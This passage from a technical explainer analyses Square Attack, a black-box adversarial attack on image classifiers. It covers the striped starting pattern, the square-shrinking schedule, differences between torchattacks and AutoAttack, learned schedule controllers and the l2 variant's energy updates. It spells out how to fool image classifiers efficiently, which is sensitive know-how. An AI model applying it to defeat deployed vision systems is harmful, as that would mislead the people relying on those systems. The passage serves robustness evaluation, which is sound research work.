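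No published experiment appears to compare one-pixel steps with ordinary squares in the same ℓ∞ search, with the same images and budget. The claim that squares beat single pixels under an ℓ∞ limit therefore rests on indirect evidence and arithmetic.

There is a fairly persuasive arithmetic argument that squares work better than single pixels on large images. In 10,000 queries, a one-pixel search can test changes to at most 10,000 of the 50,176 pixels in a ResNet-50 input, about a fifth of the image. A single early square covers a twentieth of the image with one query. One-pixel steps could match this only if a few pixels had most of the effect, which is unlikely when no value may change by more than 0.05. A CIFAR-10 image has only 1,024 pixels, so the same number of queries allows almost ten attempts per pixel, and the disadvantage may be much smaller.

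Andriushchenko and colleagues ran a pixel-by-pixel version of SimBA, but on MNIST and with a limit on the total change. The closest experiment under ℓ∞ is in *An Empirical Study of Derivative-Free-Optimization Algorithms for Targeted Black-Box Attacks* (Ughi, Abrol and Tanner, 2020), which compares several attacks that had to produce one particular wrong class. In one part of the study, the attacks could change only a selected fraction of the pixels, and Square Attack used single-pixel squares. In that setting, it found no adversarial example on ImageNet within 15,000 queries.

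This failure cannot be attributed to the one-pixel steps, because two other conditions made the task harder. The attack could change only 1,000 pixels, about 2% of a 224 by 224 image, and it had to reach a chosen wrong class, which takes far more queries than reaching any wrong class. Larger squares might have failed just as completely under the same restrictions.

Wang, Chang and colleagues (2025) argue for perturbing single pixels in *GreedyPixel*. Their attack takes one pixel at a time, tries all eight combinations of $+\epsilon$ and $-\epsilon$ in the three channels and keeps the best. They point out that changing blocks can produce only some of the perturbations that changing single pixels can, so a block search may miss the best perturbation even with unlimited queries.

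On ImageNet, Square Attack's squares never get smaller than 3 pixels, so its search cannot reach every combination of signs. On CIFAR-10 the squares shrink to a single pixel, so the search can in principle reach any combination. This argument concerns unlimited queries, whereas Square Attack is designed to succeed with few. One pass of GreedyPixel takes $32\times32\times8 = 8{,}192$ queries over a CIFAR-10 image and would take about 400,000 over a $224\times224$ image. Square Attack succeeds on half of the images in the ablation within 11 queries, while GreedyPixel uses its first 11 queries to finish one pixel and try three colours on the next.

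To make pixel-wise changes practical, Wang and colleagues start with the pixels that matter most according to a surrogate, a second network whose gradients the attacker can compute. They report that a random order is less efficient. Their results therefore show how well pixel-wise changes work with outside information about which pixels to change, which Square Attack does not have.

In *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Zarzecki and Arabas (2026) raised one randomly chosen pixel value at a time and kept the change unless it made their objective worse. They ran this search many times with different seeds on the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet pictures, and often found different successful perturbations. They wanted to show that the problem has many local optima, and did not test square updates for comparison.

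## The striped starting pattern

Every update shape in the ablation worked on an image that already carried a full-budget perturbation, because Square Attack begins by covering the picture with vertical stripes. Each stripe is one pixel wide and runs from top to bottom. For every stripe the attack draws one random sign per colour channel and moves the whole column by $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ in that channel. In row $k$, column $j$ and channel $i$, the starting perturbation is

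$$\delta_{k,j,i} = \epsilon\, s_{j,i}, \qquad s_{j,i}\in\{-1,+1\}.$$

The sign does not depend on the row $k$. As always, the attack then clips the result to valid pixel values.

The pattern for an image 224 pixels wide takes $224\times3=672$ coin flips, so there are $2^{672}$ possible patterns, about $2\times10^{202}$. The attack draws and tries only one of them. This uses one query, as any other start would, because the search needs a first loss to compare later ones with.

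Within one channel, neighbouring columns get the same sign half the time, so the bands are two pixels wide on average.

### What the start is worth

Andriushchenko and colleagues call the starting point crucial in any optimisation problem with many local minima. They tested theirs with the same ResNet-50, images and budget that they used to test the update shapes. In the table, "uniform signs" means choosing $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ at random for each pixel value separately.

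| Start | Update | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical stripes | One-colour square | 73 | 11 |
| Horizontal stripes | One-colour square | 83 | 18 |
| Randomly placed squares | One-colour square | 90 | 20 |
| Uniform signs | One-colour square | 91 | 26 |
| Vertical stripes | Scattered pixels, independent signs | 401 | 48 |
| Uniform signs | Scattered pixels, independent signs | 393 | 132 |

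No run failed on any image. With the published update, vertical stripes reduce the average number of queries by 18 compared with uniform signs, and they more than halve the median. Andriushchenko and colleagues put the gain in the average at about 25%, which is how many more queries the uniform start needs, but measured from the uniform start the reduction is 20%. The start matters much less than the update, since scattering the pixels of the square adds hundreds of queries. The ablation compares only kinds of full-budget noise and has no run that starts from the unchanged photograph, so it doesn't show how much starting from noise helps.

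In the scattered-pixel rows, stripes cut the median by 84 queries, but the average rises from 393 to 401. That increase is well within chance if the average varies between seeds by about 3%, as it does for the complete attack. If stripes saved 84 queries on every image, the average would fall to about 309. So the saving must go mainly to images that are easy to fool, and the hard ones gain nothing or even lose a little.

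This makes sense if the stripes give the search a head start. On an easy image the margin is small, and one strong perturbation may bring it to zero or close to it. A hard image needs hundreds of queries whatever the starting pattern, and such images dominate the average. With one-colour squares the median and the average fall by similar amounts, 15 and 18 queries, so the head start may help hard images about as much as easy ones. That saving is small compared with the hundreds of queries a hard image needs.

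### One query on VGG-16-BN

On VGG-16-BN, an older convolutional network, the published attack has a failure rate of 0.0% and takes a median of 1 query when it succeeds. The first query is the striped image itself, so the stripes alone fool the network on at least half of the images it classifies correctly. Successful attacks take 31 queries on average, so those that need more than the stripes take at least 61 on average.

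VGG-16-BN is also an easy target for other coarse patterns. Andriushchenko and colleagues list a median of 2 queries on the same network, but an average of 211, for an earlier attack that recolours fixed tiles with an evolutionary algorithm. The result also depends on the large perturbation budget. At $\epsilon=4/255$, less than a third of the usual 0.05, Square Attack's median on VGG-16-BN rises to 115 queries, so the stripes alone fool the network on fewer than half of the images.

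Roith, Bungert and Wacker (2026), in *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies*, reused the stripes with other search methods, two of which estimate a good direction from a cloud of random samples. These two did badly on VGG-16-BN, with failure rates of 14.9% and 17.7% and averages of about 2,000 queries, but both had a median of 1 query. Their first image must therefore have fooled the network on more than 40% of the pictures. On the ResNet-50 their medians were above 3,000, so fewer than half of their successes came from the first image. These results are weaker evidence about stripes than the original result, because Roith and colleagues add 50 squares to the stripes and optimise the squares.

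### Is high frequency the reason?

Andriushchenko and colleagues start with stripes because they found convolutional networks particularly sensitive to such patterns. They cite an earlier study of high-frequency perturbations.

Any image is a sum of waves, which are patterns of parallel light and dark bands. A wave's frequency is the number of times it repeats across the image. In an image 224 pixels wide, the finest wave alternates at every pixel and repeats 112 times.

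The Square Attack paper cites *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* by Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019). They added one wave at a time to the ImageNet validation images and measured the error rate of a normally trained ResNet-50. Each wave had an ℓ2 norm of 15.7, comparable to the stripes' norm of about 19 at $\epsilon=0.05$. The network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Some single waves pushed its accuracy below 30%, and at a norm of 24 some pushed it below 10%. Yin and colleagues point out that such a wave is a black-box attack that takes a single query. The stripes also work as a single-query attack on VGG-16-BN.

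It is well established that a fixed pattern, chosen without looking at the image, can fool a normally trained network. I would not conclude from this that the stripes work because of their *high* frequency, and the measurements don't imply it either.

Yin and colleagues' ImageNet map covers only the lowest part of the frequency range, waves that repeat up to 31 times in each direction. "All but the lowest" frequencies therefore start at fairly coarse patterns, and the finest stripes lie outside the map. They also found that successful perturbations of a normally trained network spread over all frequencies, and they warn against treating adversarial examples as strictly a high-frequency phenomenon.

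Each column draws its sign independently, so the stripes are not especially fine. Their energy (the sum of the squared changes) spreads evenly on average over all horizontal frequencies, from a uniform tint to one-pixel alternation. About 72% of it falls outside the range of the ImageNet map, compared with about 92% for uniform random signs. High frequency therefore can't be the whole explanation, because uniform random signs have a larger high-frequency share and are still the worst of the four starts.

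The two patterns differ more clearly in how concentrated their energy is. Both change every pixel value by $\epsilon$, so they have the same total energy. Uniformly random signs spread it over $224\times224=50{,}176$ waves, while vertical stripes put all of it into the 224 waves that do not vary from top to bottom. Each of those 224 waves therefore gets 224 times as much energy on average, which gives it about 15 times the amplitude.

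Tsuzuku and Sato (2018), in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, give a reason why strong single waves might matter. A filter that slides across a wave meets the same pattern everywhere, only shifted, so its output is the same wave made stronger or weaker, and the next layer does the same. They prove that for a stack of convolutional layers without non-linear steps, and with image edges that wrap around, the input directions with the largest effect on the output can be taken to be single waves. If some layers shrink the image, these directions become combinations of a few waves. Real networks have non-linear steps, so for them the proof only suggests that waves are a good place to look for such directions.

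Their experiments support this. Adding the same wave to every image changed around 40% of predictions at a perturbation size of 10/255 and around 70% at 20/255 on various architectures. Square Attack's usual budget of 0.05, or 12.75/255, falls between these sizes. The networks were most sensitive to frequencies in the middle of the range. Multilayer perceptrons, which have no convolutions, mostly lacked this weakness.

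Stripes may work because they put a lot of energy into a few hundred waves, some of which fall in the sensitive middle range. This explanation is an inference, but it fits the ablation better than one based on high frequency alone. A direct test would start Square Attack from a single wave of medium frequency, which Andriushchenko and colleagues did not try.

Later work has kept the basic finding but qualified it for robust networks. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) summarises that normally trained networks are most sensitive to medium and high frequencies, while adversarially trained networks, whose training includes attacked images, are most sensitive to low ones. Yin and colleagues had already measured this trade-off on CIFAR-10. Researchers mostly use Square Attack to test robust networks, where much of the stripes' energy would go into frequencies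 that the network resists. The ablation covers only a normally trained network, so stripes may not be the best start for the attack's main use.

The random choice of starting stripes may also matter more on robust networks. Andriushchenko and colleagues suggest this may be why their query counts varied so much between seeds on the adversarially trained MNIST network.

### Why vertical stripes beat horizontal ones

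Square Attack needs 73 queries on average when it starts from vertical stripes and 83 when it starts from horizontal ones, with medians of 11 and 18. The argument about waves doesn't explain this difference, because it applies equally to both directions. Rotating the image by 90 degrees turns vertical stripes into horizontal ones with the same energy in the same number of waves, and convolution treats rows and columns alike.

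The 10-query gap between vertical and horizontal stripes is probably real. It is roughly three standard deviations of the difference between two runs, if the average for horizontal stripes varies between seeds as little as the average for vertical ones does. But the ablation reports only one figure for horizontal stripes, on one network.

If the operation is symmetric, the asymmetry has to come from the weights, and so from the training pictures. Photographs have a top and a bottom, and standard training, including that of Yin and colleagues, crops them and flips them left to right but doesn't turn them on their side, so vertical stripes stay vertical. A network could therefore learn to rely more on fine detail from left to right than from top to bottom. This explanation is a guess. Andriushchenko and colleagues give no reason for the difference, and Roith and colleagues adopt the vertical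 direction without discussing it.

Two experiments could test the guess. The one that needs less computation repeats the single-wave test and compares the errors for purely vertical and purely horizontal waves. The other trains the same network on pictures turned by 90 degrees. If horizontal stripes then become the better start, the photographs are the cause.

### What later squares leave of the stripes

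A square replaces the stripes beneath it with one colour, but part of each stripe pattern already has that colour. Take one row of one channel, and let a lighter square cover columns 3 to 6:

```
Column    1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8
Before    +  −  −  +  −  +  +  −
After     +  −  +  +  +  +  +  −
Change    0  0  +  0  +  0  0  0
```

Only columns 3 and 5 change, each by $2\epsilon$. On average, a square placed on unmodified stripes changes half of its columns in each channel, so a uniform square changes the image in stripes. A square placed where earlier squares have already changed the stripes can change a solid patch.

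On easy images, the stripes still fill at least half of the picture when the attack ends. In the ablation, the attack succeeds on half of the images within 11 queries, so on these it tries the striped start and at most 10 squares. Even if the search accepted all 10 squares and none overlapped, they would cover 25,000 of the 50,176 pixels.

Harder images receive more squares, so they keep less of the starting pattern. The search has no practical way to restore a stripe it has painted over. The smallest square on a 224-pixel image is 3 pixels wide, so rebuilding a full-height stripe would take at least 75 exactly aligned squares, and each would have to lower the margin on its own.

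The finished perturbation is a mixture of stripes and overlapping squares, and it looks different from the output of gradient attacks. *NCIS* (2021), a study of a defence that smooths perturbations away, ran Square Attack with a limit of 300 queries and found visibly structured noise, unlike that of a white-box attack. The mean of the noise over a whole image was almost zero. Random signs would produce this anyway, because the mean of 672 independent stripes of random sign is typically within about $0.04\epsilon$ of zero, and the colours of the squares are as likely to be positive as negative.

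## The schedule that shrinks the squares

After the striped start, Square Attack proposes one square per query, and a schedule written in advance sets its width. The schedule works with $p$, the share of the image's pixels that the square covers. For an image $w$ pixels wide, the side length $h$ is the positive whole number closest to

$$\sqrt{p\cdot w^2} = w\sqrt{p}.$$

The attack starts with a chosen value of $p$, the fraction of the image that a square covers, and halves it at iterations 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 of a 10,000-iteration run. Each halving divides the square's side by $\sqrt2$, making it about 29% narrower.

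In the usual ImageNet setting, $p=0.05$ and $w=224$, so the first side is $224\times\sqrt{0.05}=50.09$, which rounds to 50. The table lists the side lengths this rule gives through the end of the schedule, along with those in the torchattacks library, which are different starting at query 500.

| Queries | Side length in the paper | Side length in the library | Repaints per pixel (paper) |
|---|---|---|---|
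| up to 10 | 50 | 50 | 0.5 |
| to 50 | 35 | 35 | 1.0 |
| to 200 | 25 | 25 | 1.9 |
| to 500 | 18 | 18 | 1.9 |
| to 1,000 | 18 | 13 | 3.2 |
| to 2,000 | 13 | 9 | 3.4 |
| to 4,000 | 9 | 6 | 3.2 |
| to 6,000 | 6 | 4 | 1.4 |
| to 8,000 | 4 | 3 | 0.6 |
| to 10,000 | 3 | 2 | 0.4 |

The last column is the number of proposals at each stage times the square's area, divided by the image's 50,176 pixels. Even if the search kept every square, the final 2,000 queries, a fifth of the run, would repaint less than half of the image.

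In the ResNet-50 ablation, the attack succeeds on half of the images while the squares are still about 50 pixels wide. The average is 73 queries, so at most 7.3% of the images can have needed 1,000 or more, since a larger share would by itself push the average above 73. The attack therefore never uses a square narrower than 18 pixels on at least nine in ten images, and the ablation provides little information about the second half of the schedule. The small squares matter for hard images, which are common on networks trained to resist attacks.

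### Why smaller squares help later

Andriushchenko and colleagues justify shrinking the squares by analogy with gradient-based optimisers, which reduce their step size over time. The step size in the convergence theorem is a different quantity. They report no runs with constant-size squares or other halving points, so the evidence for this particular schedule is how well the whole attack works.

A toy calculation shows why some shrinking should help. It assumes that the margin is a linear function of a greyscale image, with slopes that are equally steep for all pixels but random in sign. A pixel is "right" if its current perturbation lowers the margin.

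At the start, about half of the pixels are perturbed in the right direction, so repainting a square of $n$ pixels is as likely to lower the margin as to raise it, whatever the size of the square. The typical change in the margin grows with $\sqrt n$. A square 50 pixels wide typically moves the margin about ten times as far as one 5 pixels wide, so large squares are the better choice at this stage.

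Suppose the search has set 60% of the pixels correctly. A repainted square has only half of its pixels right on average, so it tends to undo progress. The expected damage grows with the number of pixels in the square, $n$, while the random variation that might outweigh it grows only with $\sqrt n$. A square 5 pixels wide still lowers the margin about one time in five. The chance falls to about 7% at 10 pixels wide and is practically zero at 50.

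In a real network, neighbouring pixels often have similar slopes, so large squares stay useful for longer than they do here. But a large square undoes more progress as the perturbation improves.

### The ninth halving

The paper's schedule has eight halvings, and torchattacks adds another at query 500. From then on, the library's squares have half the area specified in the paper, and the final fraction is $p/512$ instead of $p/256$.

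On CIFAR-10, with the library's default of $p=0.8$, the ninth halving of $p$ shrinks the squares from 2 pixels wide to 1, which starts the library's wasteful single-pixel stage.

The library may have inherited the ninth halving from the AutoAttack repository. If the original experiments also used it, the paper's list is missing an entry, and the published results come from the nine-step schedule.

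The difference between the two schedules can't matter much on a network that is easy to attack, because by the same argument as above, at most 15% of the images in the ResNet-50 ablation needed 500 queries or more. On a robust network, the images that survive the attack use the whole query limit, and the schedules differ for 95% of a full run. Anyone who reports a robustness figure from Square Attack should therefore name the implementation.

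### Other query limits

Andriushchenko and colleagues scale the schedule with the query limit, halving $p$ after 0.1, 0.5, 2, 10, 20, 40, 60 and 80% of the queries. With a limit of 5,000, the attack halves $p$ at queries 5, 25, 100, 500, 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000. With a limit of 500, only about one square has the initial size, and the attack reaches the smallest size at query 400.

The attack therefore needs its query limit set in advance. The first 500 queries of a 10,000-query run use much larger squares than a run planned for 500 queries, so the two can give different results.

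As Yatsura and colleagues describe it, AutoAttack runs Square Attack with $p=0.8$ and 5,000 queries but does not rescale the schedule, keeping the halving points of a 10,000-query run. The last two halvings therefore never happen, and $p$ ends at $0.8/64=0.0125$. torchattacks has the same default values for $p$ and the query limit but rescales by default, which gives a third schedule. The table gives the square's side length on a 32-pixel-wide CIFAR-10 image at six points of a 5,000-query run.

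| Query | $p=0.3$, rescaled (paper) | $p=0.8$, not rescaled (AutoAttack) | $p=0.8$, rescaled, nine halvings (library) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 | 29 | 29 |
| 30 | 9 | 20 | 14 |
| 300 | 6 | 10 | 7 |
| 1,500 | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| 2,500 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 4,500 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

Yatsura and colleagues compared the first two schedules on 16 robustly trained CIFAR-10 classifiers, using 1,000 images and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. With a limit of 500 queries, the AutoAttack schedule gave lower robust accuracy on all 16 classifiers, by 1.2 percentage points on average. With 5,000 queries, the limit AutoAttack uses, the rescaled schedule gave lower robust accuracy on all 16, by 1.7 points on average. At that limit, AutoAttack's own schedule therefore makes these classifiers look slightly more robust than the rescaled schedule does.

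The reversal makes sense if large squares bring quick progress and small ones are needed for the last corrections. But the schedules differ in the initial fraction and in the rescaling, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

The result also doesn't carry over to ImageNet. On two robust ImageNet networks, where the rescaled schedule started from 0.05, the AutoAttack schedule was more than 5 points better at 500 queries. At 5,000 queries it led by 1.3 and 0.5 points, but those gaps are about as large as the standard errors or smaller.

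### Choosing the initial fraction

Andriushchenko and colleagues call the initial fraction their method's only free parameter. This slightly overstates the case, because the halving points also had to be chosen, but users normally leave those unchanged.

*Square Attack* tests how much $p$ matters by attacking the normally trained ResNet-50 with ten values between 0.0125 and 0.4, which give first squares 25 to 142 pixels wide. The failure rate is 0.0% for every value, the average stays below 140 queries and the median below 20. The average is 73 queries at $p=0.05$, so a poor choice of $p$ can nearly double it.

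Square Attack concludes that its attack matches or beats earlier methods at every value tested. This is clearly true for the median, since SignHunter's is 39. For the average, the stated bound of 140 queries does not quite establish it, because SignHunter's average is 129.

A flat result on this easy network also doesn't imply a flat result on a robust one.

The values that Andriushchenko and colleagues use themselves vary a good deal:

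- For ordinary ImageNet networks under an ℓ∞ budget, they use 0.05.
- When the attacker wants one particular wrong class, they use 0.01. On Inception v3 this gives a first square 30 pixels wide instead of 67.
- For a defence that averages the classifier's output over random points near the image, they use 0.3 on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.
- For robust MNIST networks, the main text gives 0.8 in the comparison with white-box attacks, while the supplement gives 0.3 for all models on MNIST and CIFAR-10. On a 28-pixel image the first square is 25 pixels wide in one case and 15 in the other.

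The MNIST discrepancy matters to anyone who wants to reproduce those results, and the text does not resolve it.

A targeted attack probably needs a smaller start because it takes thousands of queries and many small corrections. The pattern is similar in *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), which adapts the approach to attacks that may change only a few pixels or a small patch. In the instructions for its code, untargeted attacks on single pixels start at 0.3 and targeted ones at 0.1. For patches, the values are 0.4 and 0.1. For thin frames around the image, however, both kinds start at 0.5. These schedules are also hand-made, although the code has an option that keeps the fraction constant.

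A black-box tester cannot simply try several values of $p$ and keep the best, because the target is unknown and every trial uses queries, which the attack tries to save. Testing ten values on one hard image could take 100,000 queries, when the attack itself is limited to 10,000. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore consider it important that the results depend so little on $p$.

Researchers who test their own defence are less constrained, since they can query it as often as their computing time allows. Andriushchenko and colleagues describe 0.05 as the best-performing value in their ResNet-50 ablation, so the average of 73 queries was achieved with a tuned parameter. They kept 0.05 for Inception v3 and VGG-16-BN, so the results on those two networks better indicate what an attacker who can't tune should expect.

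### A schedule that reacts to the attack

All the schedules so far depend only on the number of queries, so they shrink the square at the same moment whether every recent proposal has helped or none has. Meta Square Attack, by Yatsura and colleagues, uses small networks called controllers to choose the square's size and colour. Their input includes whether recent proposals have helped. The rest of the method is the same as in Square Attack under an ℓ∞ budget.

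The size controller has two hidden layers of ten units each, about 150 adjustable numbers in all. Its first input is the elapsed time, $\log_2(t/5000+1)$ at query $t$, which runs from 0 to 1. Its second input is a running measure of success:

$$R^t = \gamma R^{t-1} + (1-\gamma)\,\frac{r^t}{0.25}, \qquad R^0 = 1.$$

Here $r^t$ is 1 if the latest proposal improved the loss and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ determines how quickly old results lose influence. If a quarter of recent proposals succeed, $R$ stays near 1. If none do, it falls towards 0. The attack converts the controller's output to a width between one pixel and the largest allowed.

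The colour controller gives each of the eight colours a score based on the elapsed time and that colour's recent success. The attack then draws a colour at random, with higher-scoring colours more likely, but every colour keeps a minimum probability so the search keeps testing all of them.

Training a controller requires gradients, so Yatsura and colleagues used their own network, a ResNet-18 adversarially trained on CIFAR-10. They ran attacks of 1,000 queries on 1,000 images and trained the controllers to make each proposal increase the classifier's error as much as possible at the next step. They ignored its effect on later steps because gradients traced back through a thousand random steps are too noisy to use.

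Rounding widths to whole numbers caused another difficulty, because a tiny change in the controller's output usually leaves the rounded width the same, and the gradient is then zero. Training therefore used squares of fractional width, whose outermost pixels blend the new colour with the old one. For a square of width 4, for example, the inner 3 by 3 pixels take the full colour, the edge pixels take half of it and the corner pixels a quarter. The actual attack uses whole-number widths.

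Once trained, the controllers need only the target's scores. Neither input depends on the kind of image, so the same controllers can run against any dataset. The table shows how many percentage points lower the measured robust accuracy is than with the better of the two hand-made schedules (the paper's and AutoAttack's) at each limit.

| Target networks | 500 queries | 1,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
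| 16 robust CIFAR-10 networks, average | 4.3 | 3.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| 2 robust CIFAR-100 networks | 3.5 and 4.9 | 2.1 and 4.5 | 0.8 and 1.1 | 0.1 and 0.4 |
| 2 robust ImageNet networks | 1.9 and 2.1 | 1.8 and 2.0 | 1.9 and 2.3 | 1.2 and 2.3 |

On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the learned version's advantage is large for short runs and nearly gone at 5,000 queries. On one CIFAR-10 network, the learned version was 0.1 points worse at 5,000 queries. On ImageNet, the gains last longer but are less certain, because the standard errors are about 1 to 1.5 points.

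On undefended ImageNet networks with a budget of 0.05, the learned schedule was compared only with the paper's. At 500 queries, it left ResNet-50 with 2.9% robust accuracy, against 8.8% for the paper's schedule, and Inception v3 with 10.2%, against 16.6%. On Inception v3 it did slightly worse than the paper's schedule at the two higher query limits, with 1.3% against 1.0% at 5,000 queries.

The largest gains came in targeted attacks. With 2,500 queries, the share of images that the ResNet-50 initially classified correctly and that the attack failed to move to the target class fell from 62.5% to 27.8%. Part of this gain probably reflects a weak baseline, because the hand-made schedule started at 0.01, a value that Andriushchenko and colleagues chose for runs of up to 100,000 queries. In a run of 2,500, the squares start just as small and shrink forty times faster. Yatsura and colleagues note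 that the size of the gain depends on how well the hand-made schedule suits the problem.

Most of the improvement in short runs comes from the size controller. Yatsura and colleagues tested the two controllers separately on a robust CIFAR-10 network. At 500 queries, learned sizes with uniformly random colours reduced measured robust accuracy from 80.6% to 76.9%, and adding learned colours changed nothing. At 5,000 queries, learned sizes alone gave 67.6%, compared with 67.5% for the paper's schedule, and the small remaining gain came from the colours. The controllers were trained only on runs of 1,000 queries, so 5,000 was well outside their training range.

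Like the hand-made schedules, the learned one shrinks the squares over time, but how fast depends on the success rate. To isolate this effect, Yatsura and colleagues fed the controller artificial runs, each with a fixed chance of success for every proposal. The higher that chance, the more slowly the squares shrank. They reason that frequent success with large squares means the coarse pattern can still improve, so it is too early to work on details.

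Artificial runs also tested whether the controller could find a suitable square size without being told it. In these runs, a proposal succeeded with probability 0.4 if the square was no wider than a hidden target and 0.1 if it was wider. The target either stayed constant or changed linearly, unlike anything in training, and the controller's sizes followed it reasonably well.

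## The version for a limit on total change

Repainting a square works under a per-pixel limit because the limit applies to each pixel value separately. An ℓ2 limit applies to the total change across the image, so an attack that changes one area more must change another less. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore kept the search loop and replaced the update.

The simplest way to reuse the old update is to add a square and project the result back within the limit. Suppose the perturbation already has the full ℓ2 size of 5, and the attack adds a square of size 3 where the image carries no perturbation. The total is $\sqrt{25+9}\approx5.83$, so the projection shrinks the whole perturbation to 86% of its strength, and an update that should have been local weakens the perturbation everywhere else in the image. After ten such accepted steps, a pattern from the start has about a fifth of its strength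 left.

Another option is to change every pixel value by the same small amount and search only over the signs, as SignHunter does for an ℓ2 limit. With $d$ pixel values, each moves by $\epsilon/\sqrt d$. For a 224×224 colour image and $\epsilon = 5$, that is 0.013, or about 3 of the 255 brightness steps. The perturbation always uses the full budget, but the attack can never concentrate it on a few pixels. Andriushchenko and colleagues note, citing earlier work, that successful ℓ2 perturbations tend to change some pixels a lot and many others hardly at all.

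### Emptying one window to fill another

Let $\nu=\hat{x}-x$ be the current perturbation. The algorithm keeps its accounts in energy, the sum of the squared changes, because the energies of separate regions simply add up. One step goes as follows:

1. Take the side length $h$ from the schedule, which starts from $p=0.1$ on ImageNet and never goes below 3 pixels. Draw two $h$ by $h$ windows, $W_1$ and $W_2$, at independent random positions.
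2. Calculate the unused energy, $\epsilon_{\text{unused}}^2=\epsilon^2-\|\nu\|_2^2$.
3. Take a fixed pattern $\eta$, turned by 90 degrees half the time, and divide it by its own ℓ2 size. The result, $\eta^*$, has size 1.
4. In each colour channel $i$, draw a sign $\rho$ of $+1$ or $-1$. Scale the perturbation that $W_1$ already holds to size 1 and add the signed pattern:
$$\nu_{\text{temp}}=\rho\,\eta^*+\frac{\nu_{W_1,i}}{\|\nu_{W_1,i}\|_2}.$$
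5. Calculate the size that the channel can afford, where $c$ is the number of channels:
$$\epsilon^i_{\text{avail}}=\sqrt{\|\nu_{W_1\cup W_2,\,i}\|_2^2+\epsilon_{\text{unused}}^2/c}.$$
6. Set the perturbation in $W_2$ to zero. Then write $\nu_{\text{temp}}$ into $W_1$, rescaled to size $\epsilon^i_{\text{avail}}$.

The attack then clips the image to valid pixel values, queries the classifier and keeps the result if the margin has fallen.

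Clipping leaves some energy unused. A pixel that is already almost white can't become much lighter, so clipping cuts off part of its change and makes the perturbation smaller than the limit allows. The next proposal puts the unused energy into $W_1$.

Step 4 adds the old and new patterns with equal weight, however strong the old one was. The windows may overlap. On a 224-pixel image, the first windows are 71 pixels wide, and about half of all pairs share pixels. The formula in step 5 uses the union of the windows, so it counts the shared energy once. The shared pixels end up with the new pattern because the algorithm fills $W_1$ last.

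Emptying a window also restores the original pixels there, which the ℓ∞ version can almost never do. But every proposal makes several changes at once. $W_2$ loses its perturbation, whatever was in $W_1$ changes strength, and a new pattern appears. A query measures only their combined effect on the margin. Wang found that painting several squares per query slows the ℓ∞ attack, probably for the same reason, but under an ℓ2 limit some changes have to be combined because the energy for a new pattern must be taken from elsewhere in the perturbation.

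### One step in numbers

Take a colour image with a budget of 5 and a current perturbation of size 4.9. The unused energy is $25-24.01=0.99$, which gives each of the three channels 0.33. Suppose the windows don't overlap, and in the red channel $W_1$ holds a perturbation of size 0.48 and $W_2$ one of size 0.64. Together they hold $\sqrt{0.48^2+0.64^2}=0.8$, so their energy is 0.64. With invented values for green and blue, the step looks like this:

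| Channel | Energy in both windows | Share of unused energy | Available energy | New size in $W_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.985 |
| Green | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.831 |
| Blue | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.82 | 0.906 |

In the red channel, the perturbation in $W_1$ roughly doubles, from 0.48 to 0.985, and the perturbation in $W_2$ disappears. If the new pattern is unrelated to the old one, each accounts for half of the new energy, so the old pattern also grows, from 0.48 to about 0.70.

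The total energy after the step also equals the square of the budget, 25. Before the step, the windows have an energy of 1.49 and the rest of the image has $24.01-1.49=22.52$. Afterwards $W_1$ has $0.97+0.69+0.82=2.48$, and $22.52+2.48=25$.

### Why the size is always exactly ε

That the total comes to 25 is no accident of the example. Andriushchenko and colleagues state as a proposition that the update $\delta$ always satisfies

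$$\|\hat{x}+\delta-x\|_2=\epsilon$$

before clipping. The proof is an energy count. In channel $i$, the step leaves everything outside the two windows alone, and inside them only $W_1$ holds any perturbation afterwards. Step 6 gives it the energy

$$(\epsilon^i_{\text{avail}})^2=\|\nu_{W_1\cup W_2,\,i}\|_2^2+\frac{\epsilon_{\text{unused}}^2}{c}.$$

Each channel therefore has its old energy plus $\epsilon_{\text{unused}}^2/c$. Adding up the $c$ channels gives

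$$\|\nu\|_2^2+\epsilon_{\text{unused}}^2=\|\nu\|_2^2+\epsilon^2-\|\nu\|_2^2=\epsilon^2 .$$

The projection onto the ℓ2 limit then changes nothing. Clipping to valid pixel values can only shrink a change, so the classifier receives an image with a perturbation of size $\epsilon$ or slightly less.

The argument assumes that step 4 produces a nonzero result to rescale. This fails if the old perturbation in $W_1$ is exactly opposite to the new pattern, which should almost never happen. More often, $W_1$ lies entirely inside a region that an earlier step emptied, and the formula divides zero by zero. This becomes more likely as the windows shrink. The torchattacks code avoids the problem by adding $10^{-12}$ to the denominator, so an empty window receives the new pattern.

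### What torchattacks does differently

torchattacks departs from the algorithm in step 5. Andriushchenko and colleagues calculate the energy of the two windows separately for each channel. torchattacks adds it up over all channels and then gives that total to every one of them. With three channels, it uses the windows' energy three times, so the perturbation becomes too large and the code shrinks the whole of it back to size $\epsilon$.

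In the example above, the pooled energy is 1.49, so each channel of $W_1$ gets $1.49+0.33=1.82$. The total energy is then $22.52+3\times1.82=27.98$ instead of 25, and the code scales every pixel value's change by 0.945. This leaves $W_1$ with an energy of 4.88, almost twice what the paper's rule gives it, and makes the changes outside the windows 5.5% smaller.

The library's steps are therefore larger than the paper's and no longer local, although the fading is milder than with the naive update at the start of this section. The three channels also end up equally strong in $W_1$, while the paper's rule lets them differ. The two rules agree on greyscale images, which have only one channel to pool. Larger steps could help early in a run and hurt later, so it is unclear how much the difference affects results on colour images. torchattacks also rounds even side lengths up to the next odd number,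 so a 50-pixel window becomes 51 pixels wide.

### A pattern with two centres

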